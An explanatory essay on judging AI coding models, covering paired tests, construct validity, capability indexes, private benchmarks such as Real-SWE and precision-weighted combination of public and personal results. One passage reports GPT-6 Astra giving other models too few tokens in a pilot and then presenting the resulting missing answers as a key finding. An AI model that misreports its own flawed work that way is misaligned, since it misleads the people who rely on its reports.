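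A paired test makes the newcomer's advantage look overwhelming. The newcomer passed 21 tasks that the incumbent had failed, and the incumbent passed none that the newcomer failed, which gives a p-value of about one in a million. Running the newcomer more often would only confirm its 70% pass rate. The owner can correct the mistake by running the incumbent on the saved tasks again, because it will pass about 21 of them too.

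That example assumes every failure was bad luck. But some failures are lasting, meaning the model would fail the task every time, perhaps because it doesn't understand part of the project. The table shows three cases. In each, both models still pass 70% of the owner's work as a whole, and the newcomer's failures are independent of the incumbent's.

| Incumbent's 30 failures | Incumbent, on record | Incumbent, run again | Newcomer |
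|---|---|---|---|
| All bad luck | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 bad luck, 20 lasting | 0% | 29% | 70% |
| All lasting | 0% | 0% | 70% |

In the last row, running the incumbent again changes nothing. The newcomer really is better at those 30 tasks, but it isn't better overall. Switching to it would fix 21 failures but introduce about 21 new ones among the 70 tasks that the incumbent passed, and the owner saved none of those 70.

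The saved tasks can still help the owner decide how to use the newcomer. If the incumbent consistently fails them, the owner can keep it for everyday work and use the newcomer when it fails, which would solve about 91 of the 100 tasks. If the incumbent failed by chance, the owner could get the same 91 by rerunning the incumbent on the tasks it failed. Five more runs of each saved task are usually enough to distinguish the two cases, since a model with a 70% chance of passing would fail all five only 0.2% of the time.

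Real models share many weaknesses, so a new model will often do worse on the saved tasks than this example suggests. But some weaknesses differ between models. In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code passed one task in all nine runs and Codex passed it in six. On another, Claude Code passed four times and Codex never did. On six of the 15 tasks that both attempted, one agent passed some runs and failed others, while the other got the same result every time. Tasks that are difficult for one model may therefore be too easy or too hard to be informative about another.

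Models may also keep failing a task because the task is broken. In OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, 35.5% had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. A new model that passes such a task may have guessed the required details or remembered them from training, so the owner should read its solution before treating the pass as evidence of greater capability.

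To compare the models fairly, the owner needs to choose tasks without looking at the incumbent's results. They could save every tenth request, whether or not the incumbent succeeded, and run both models on each one from the same starting commit. The saved failures can go in a separate collection to test whether a new model can do something the old one can't.

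## Whether results from one project hold for other work

Suppose the photo developer has closed every leak, chosen tasks without looking at the incumbent's results and run each task enough times, and one model clearly beats the other on the photo program. The developer also maintains a client's website and wants to know whether the same model will be better there. People who read about the result online want to know whether the model is better at programming in general. The developer can't answer either question by running the photo tasks more times, because both are about work that the benchmark doesn't sample.

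### What makes a score valid

People can't observe a model's programming ability directly, so they must infer it from the model's results on tasks. Researchers call such an ability a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a test's scores reflect it.

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, October 2026) examined nine benchmarks that AI companies had cited in their reports on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little information to analyze. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with a statement of the ability they were meant to measure, so the researchers inferred it for the other six. Five of the eight used a pass rate as their only main score. The researchers describe these as possible threats to validity and don't conclude that any of the benchmarks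 is invalid.

An engineer can look for several kinds of evidence that a personal benchmark measures the intended ability. The weakest is *face validity*, which means that the test appears to measure that ability. Tasks from an engineer's own commits have high face validity.

*Content validity* is how well a benchmark covers the work it is meant to measure. Berndt and colleagues point out that a benchmark that checks whether code passes tests may show how well a model implements things, but not necessarily whether it can understand requirements, design a system, review code or maintain it. The photo developer can check coverage by logging a month of work. If only a fifth of the hours went on fixing bugs but 18 of the 20 tasks are bug fixes, the benchmark misses most of the job, and the developer can add other kinds of tasks. But tasks from the photo program can't support a general claim, because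 they leave out the languages, team sizes and kinds of software that the developer never works with.

DeepSWE's 113 tasks come from 91 projects in five programming languages, so it has little more than one task per project. It can show how models do on a typical project but, unlike a personal benchmark, is almost no help in judging how they do on a particular one.

The next kind of evidence is agreement with related measures, or *convergent validity*. The developer could compare each model's pass rate with the share of its everyday code changes that the developer merges without edits. Matching rankings would be encouraging, but with few models they could easily be luck. Two unrelated rankings of three models have a one in six chance of matching exactly, compared with one in 120 for five models.

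A score should also not correlate with things it isn't meant to measure, a property called *discriminant validity*. One of the broken graders at Meta scored work by length alone. A benchmark's owner can check for a similar fault by seeing whether the highest-scoring models are the ones that write the most code.

For someone choosing a model, the most useful evidence is *predictive validity*, or whether the score predicts a later outcome. Before switching, the developer could write down a prediction, such as "I'll merge more of B's changes unedited", and then assign each new job to a model by coin toss. If the developer merges about 70% of the changes and each model does 20 jobs, the gap between the merge rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so even a month or two of work can confirm only a large difference.

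At Epoch AI, one test result carried over to actual use. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests of AI on staff work because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work.

According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models, so it built its own benchmark from messier requests. One task consists of an error trace and the single word "fix". Another names the wrong part of the program as the cause of a problem, to test whether the model will object.

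Claude Fable 5 set a record of 72.9% on the benchmark. Nate Schmidt, the engineer who maintains it, also has a personal test in which a model must build a rocket in a flight simulator and land it on the moon. An earlier Opus model tried for at least 12 hours and never landed, while Fable 5 landed in a couple of hours. The two results agree, but the moon test has only one run per model, and Anthropic published the story to promote its product.

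### The case for carrying results over

Models' abilities at different kinds of work are related, so a result from the photo program is some evidence of how a model will do on the client's website. A model that does well on most tests usually does well on a new one, and Epoch AI's capability index depends on this pattern.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They combined about 40 benchmarks and about 200 models, few of which had taken all the same tests. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside points for lucky guesses, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

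`score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))`

This is the exam curve from earlier with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Suppose two AI models have capabilities of 0 and 2, and every slope is 1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, they should score 50% and 88%. On a harder one with a difficulty of 1, they should score 27% and 73%. The second model scores higher on every benchmark, though the size of its lead varies. If the curve were exactly right, one sound comparison on the photo program would show which model was better at everything.

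Ho and colleagues call the single number over-simplified, and warn that companies can train models to do well on particular benchmarks without improving them in general. They offer some reassurance by saying that the resulting ranking was plausible and matched their experience of using the models, but this is mostly face validity.

Scores by subject give a better idea of the fit than the overall index. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, a difference of six points. Its overall lead is two points over Fable 5.1 and four over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the leading models, then, the overall score can leave out differences between subjects that are larger than the gaps between models.

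A two-point lead is also less significant than it looks, because model scores on such an index can move when Epoch adds data, even if the models haven't changed. Lee gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 in late October.

Another general index reverses the order. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five below Fable 5.1. Both organizations aim to measure general capability, but they chose different tests.

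None of this is a serious problem for tracking progress over years, which was Ho and colleagues' purpose. A current leading model is so far ahead of one from 2024 that it should win on nearly any project, including one nobody has tested. When two models are close in capability, a win on one project is much weaker evidence of which will do better on the next. Even an odd test can track general quality for a while, as Willison's pelican test did until April 2026.

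In Epoch's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three public benchmarks of paid digital work outside programming. They predicted that models would become more useful in practice as their scores rose, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to mean that a model could take over a whole job.

### Where the leaders' results diverge

By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. But when Epoch graded them by hand on tasks from its own work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, according to Hong's report.

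Each percentage is the share of a rubric that the work satisfied, and Epoch would consider a task fit to automate only at 100%. In the previous round, GPT-6 Astra, which also averaged 65%, ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment.

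Public coding benchmarks consist largely of clearly defined work, which may explain some of the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, offers a similar explanation in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and reports mostly negative feedback from users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with. Collected opinions are weak evidence on their own, but these agree with Epoch's grades.

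The gap still shouldn't count for too much. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round was about as small, two or three tasks could account for most of the 17 points. In October, the leading models were close on the index and tied at 65% on Epoch's work, so the index isn't always misleading. Epoch's tasks also sample only one organization's work, just as a personal benchmark samples only one engineer's.

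Results from a small benchmark can fail to hold for a larger project on the same subject. Opus won Luu's small game-playing benchmark, but GPT seemed better on the full project. In the small version, the model gets one prompt to write a program that plays the card game Lost Cities and takes at most ten milliseconds per move. A run at a high effort setting costs about $10.

The full project was to build a player of superhuman strength. When left alone, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both proposed approaches that couldn't work. With direction, GPT-5.5 needed less prodding than Opus 4.8 to stay on track. Fable 5 started with the same bad ideas, but after 15 to 20 corrections it could work effectively by itself, which neither of the other two managed.

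The small test measures how good a program a model can write in one attempt. The project depended more on how a model responds when its program plays badly. Luu's repeated runs could make the small test's scores steadier without making the test more like the project. But the project's result was one person's impression of two models on one job, with no blind grading. GPT may simply have suited Luu's way of giving directions.

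Luu found the same conflict with public tests. Opus scored far above GPT on two benchmarks of how well models detect false information or avoid making things up, and on one of them Opus 4.8 had a detection rate of 95%, including on software. Yet Luu and a handful of others had seen Opus make up explanations more often than GPT while debugging. Luu suspects that detecting a false statement in a prompt is a different ability from resisting a convenient theory about a bug, but hasn't run the experiments to find out.

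Public coding benchmarks can also contradict each other. Luu complains in *Bad benchmarks and evals* that people cite DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench to prove that their favorite model is best.

| Benchmark | Order of the models |
|---|---|
| DeepSWE | GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 about equal, then Opus 4.8 |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8, then GPT-5.6 Sol |

Opus 4.8 ranks behind GPT-5.5 on one benchmark and ahead of GPT-5.5's successor on the other. Someone could cite either result to claim that one company is a generation ahead, but Luu finds neither claim believable. The conflict may be partly due to chance. Only a few DeepSWE tasks separate the leading models, and Luu estimates that replacing a handful of the roughly 100 tasks could put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5.

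Luu also doubts that such scores predict which models people will use. GPT-5.5 beat the Claude Opus models on most of these benchmarks, and OpenAI was giving free tokens to companies, including Luu's employer. Most people there kept using Claude, and Anthropic's business grew much faster than OpenAI's, so the scores did not predict the market. Usage is only loose evidence of quality, though, since people also choose a model out of habit or because they like its harness.

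### Private code from several companies

*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a benchmark that falls between a personal benchmark and a public one. Specific Labs licensed private code from several companies, including the code for an events app with more than 200,000 users and a service that processes bank statements. In one task, a billing service has been sending invoices without tax. Each business on the platform handles tax differently, and the model must find the rules in the code and use a test version of an outside tax service.

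Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each of the ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 runs. The middle column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and harness | Runs solved, of 80 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
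| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 13 | 16.2% |

Fable leads Astra by four runs, the equivalent of half a task. The 640 runs cover only ten tasks, which is a very small sample. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare adding tasks with adding runs, the gap between two models on Real-SWE has a standard error of about 12 points, and extra runs on the same tasks would not bring it below 10.5. Even the 22-point gap between first and last place is slightly less than two standard errors. If task difficulty varies less from model to model than assumed, the true uncertainty is smaller.

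The order of the top two is still somewhat informative because it matches other evidence. Fable 5.1 also beats Astra on Epoch's software engineering score and, by 70 to 67, on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Those two public indexes may share some tests, but Real-SWE's code is private. The three coding measures agree about these two models while the general indexes disagree, as one would expect if coding ability is better defined than general capability. An engineer who found Fable 5.1 ahead on their own project could reasonably expect it to be ahead on another, though perhaps by a small margin.

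Models with similar scores on public benchmarks can get very different results on private projects. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-5.6 Sol equal to Astra on general intelligence and only two points lower on coding, but Astra solved twice as many runs on Real-SWE. With ten tasks, Sol's result could be bad luck, or it could reflect a real weakness on unfamiliar company code that public benchmarks missed. Testing both models on more private projects would help show which explanation is right.

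### A general claim from one company's tests

In the spring of 2025, a founder of a small security company used private tests to make a much bigger claim, that AI models had hardly become more useful since the previous August, whatever the published benchmarks showed.

The company's product uses AI to search large codebases for security holes. It began in June 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the team switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its internal benchmark scores rose toward the maximum almost immediately, and the written reports improved too. The team then tried nearly every major release. An updated version of Sonnet helped a little, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped even less. No other model significantly improved the benchmark scores or the developers' ability to find new bugs, including OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of the other startup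 founders the author spoke to, who worked in different industries, had been similarly disappointed.

These tests support only the conclusion that newer models did little to improve this scanner, and even that result has other possible explanations. Benchmark scores were already near the maximum, although the count of new bugs could still rise, and the founder said the scanner still fell well short of human testers. The team had also developed its prompts and software around particular models. Another engineer doing similar work had seen the same pattern but thought the reasoning models might need different prompts, which that engineer's team hadn't seriously worked on. The founder's team also hadn't tried GPT-4.5, because it cost too much to use in the product.

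The founder went much further, inferring that the gains AI companies reported didn't reflect general ability or economic usefulness, and that cheating probably explained some of them. Extending the scanner result to all useful work assumes that other work would have shown the same lack of progress. The other founders' stories give that assumption some support, but nobody had counted the companies that saw an improvement. One person at a market research firm reported the opposite. In about six months, AI tools there had gone from being the subject of a one-hour training course to being able to automate about half of the firm's work.

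As in Willison's weekend on sqlite-utils, a lack of visible improvement could mean that the models were about equal or that the work didn't reveal the difference between them. Cheating could also explain high public scores, but we can't distinguish it from the other two explanations using the scanner's results.

Later evidence is mixed for 2025 but much clearer for the period after it. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether a paying client would accept the work. When it launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, which supports the founder's complaint that impressive exam scores hadn't led to useful work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8% and Opus 4.8 8.3%. Part of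 the increase came from better software around the models.

Model performance on security work also changed quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. Luu's account is closer to the founder's work. In 2026, Luu easily used a model to produce an endless stream of real bugs, some of them security problems, with no known false alarms. Around the same time, a friend of Luu's spent a day sorting through false reports that Anthropic had generated with Mythos, a stronger model. Luu concluded that the setup around a model matters at least as much as having the latest one. If so, the scanner's setup may have contributed as much as the models to its lack of progress in early 2025.

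The founder's measurements could still be right, because they covered an earlier set of models. But anyone who read them as a sign that progress was ending made a bad forecast. Finding that the latest models didn't help with one product doesn't show whether the next ones will.

### Combining public and private results

An engineer who has both public scores and a personal benchmark doesn't have to pick one and ignore the other. The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two estimates of model B's lead, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard errors, the formulas are:

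`combined lead = (d₁/s₁² + d₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)`

`standard error = 1 / sqrt(1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)`

Suppose an owner estimates from public results that model B leads model A by 5 points, with a standard error of 8. The owner's own test puts A ahead by 8 points, with a standard error of 10, which could come from about 30 tasks if the models differed on 30% of them. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error (1/64 and 1/100) gives the public results 61% of the total weight. The combined estimate is almost exactly a tie, with A ahead by 0.1 points and a standard error of 6.2, so either model could still be ahead by as much as 12 points.

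The two results differ by 13 points, and the standard error of that difference is nearly 13, so chance could easily make them appear to contradict each other. The owner therefore doesn't need a theory about why the project favors A.

The public standard error of 8 combines two sources of uncertainty. One is the benchmark's own standard error, which might be only 3 for a large public benchmark. The other is that the owner's project may differ from the average public project. If a model's lead typically varies by 7.4 points from one project to another, the total is the square root of 3² + 7.4², or about 8. Leaving out the variation between projects would give the public results far too much weight.

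The same split shows why one set of evidence can support different answers to different questions. Variation between projects weakens the owner's test as evidence of general capability, because the test covers only one project.

| Question | Public lead for B | Owner's lead for B | Combined lead for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better on this project? | 5 ± 8 | −8 ± 10 | −0.1 ± 6.2 |
| Which model is better on projects in general? | 5 ± 3 | −8 ± 12.4 | 4.3 ± 2.9 |

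The figures after ± are standard errors. On the second question, where the owner's test gets only 5% of the weight, B is probably ahead. The owner can therefore treat the choice for their own project as a tie, buy the cheaper model, and still agree with people who say B is more capable.

Choosing the 7.4 is the hard part. Epoch found a 17-point gap between models that roughly tie on its index, which suggests that large variations happen, but this is a single case and uses rubric scores instead of pass rates. An owner who doesn't know the right figure can try 5 and 15 to see whether the decision changes. With 15, the public results count for much less, and A comes out about 4 points ahead on the project.

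Both leads also have to be measured on the same scale. A point on Epoch's index isn't a percentage point on a test. Because of the S-shaped curve, the same difference in capability also produces a large gap in scores on a benchmark of medium difficulty and a tiny one on an easy benchmark. Public benchmarks are best for this comparison when the models' pass rates on them are close to their pass rates on the owner's tasks. Two public indexes built from many of the same tests should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

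Weighting accounts for imprecision but not bias. If the hidden tests favor A's habits, or if a company tuned B to the public benchmark, the combined estimate will include that error and its stated uncertainty will be too small. The owner has to look for such problems before combining the results, and either fix them or leave out the affected result.

### What pooling many engineers' tests would fix

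In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho tried the best AI agents on tasks he did regularly, and they failed all of them. He argued that more people should do this kind of testing. By October 2026, his colleagues had expanded the idea into a test of six models on 11 tasks from staff work. Engineers at many companies could similarly pool the results of their personal benchmarks.

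Pooling benchmarks from many engineers would help mainly by sampling projects as well as tasks. Suppose 50 engineers each run two models once on 20 tasks, and the other figures stay as above. Each engineer's estimate of the gap between the models on their own project has a standard error of about 12 points. Averaging all 50 estimates gives the gap on projects in general with a standard error of about 2 points. If one engineer instead wrote 1,000 tasks for a single project, the standard error would be 1.7 points for that project but about 7.6 points for projects in general.

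A pool of benchmarks would also show how much the lead varies between projects, so nobody would have to guess a figure like 7.4. A benchmark with a broken grader would stand out if its results were very different from those of similar projects.

Some general conclusions do seem to hold after this much testing. Max Bittker, whose startup builds training environments for models, told Luu that results vary so much between tasks and runs that the confusion about new models is no surprise. But extensive benchmarking had made him confident of a few specific claims, such as that Opus models recover from confusing situations much better than Sonnet models.

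Pooling can't remove a bias that most of the contributors share. If 40 of the 50 engineers use Claude every day, and their instructions and harnesses unfairly raise its score by 5 points, the average will be off by 4 points however many engineers join in the same proportions. The disappointed startup founders of 2025 were an informal pool, and many of them may have built their products around the same few models. People with surprising results may also be more eager to contribute. And if everyone builds tasks from merged commits with good tests, the pool will still lack work that nobody finished or that tests can't grade.

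FrontierCode, one of the benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues studied, is already close to a pool of this kind. The maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 private tasks and set the criteria for each. Automated checks and a model judge apply those criteria, and a solution scores zero if it fails any that the maintainers consider essential. Like a personal benchmark, FrontierCode draws on what owners know about their own projects. It covers a much wider range of code, though only from open-source projects whose maintainers were willing to take part.

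Even a perfect pool would give an engineer only the average lead across projects, which they could use as the public figure in the formula. If B leads A by 4 points on average and its lead varies by 7.4 points between projects, A would still be the better model on about three projects in ten.
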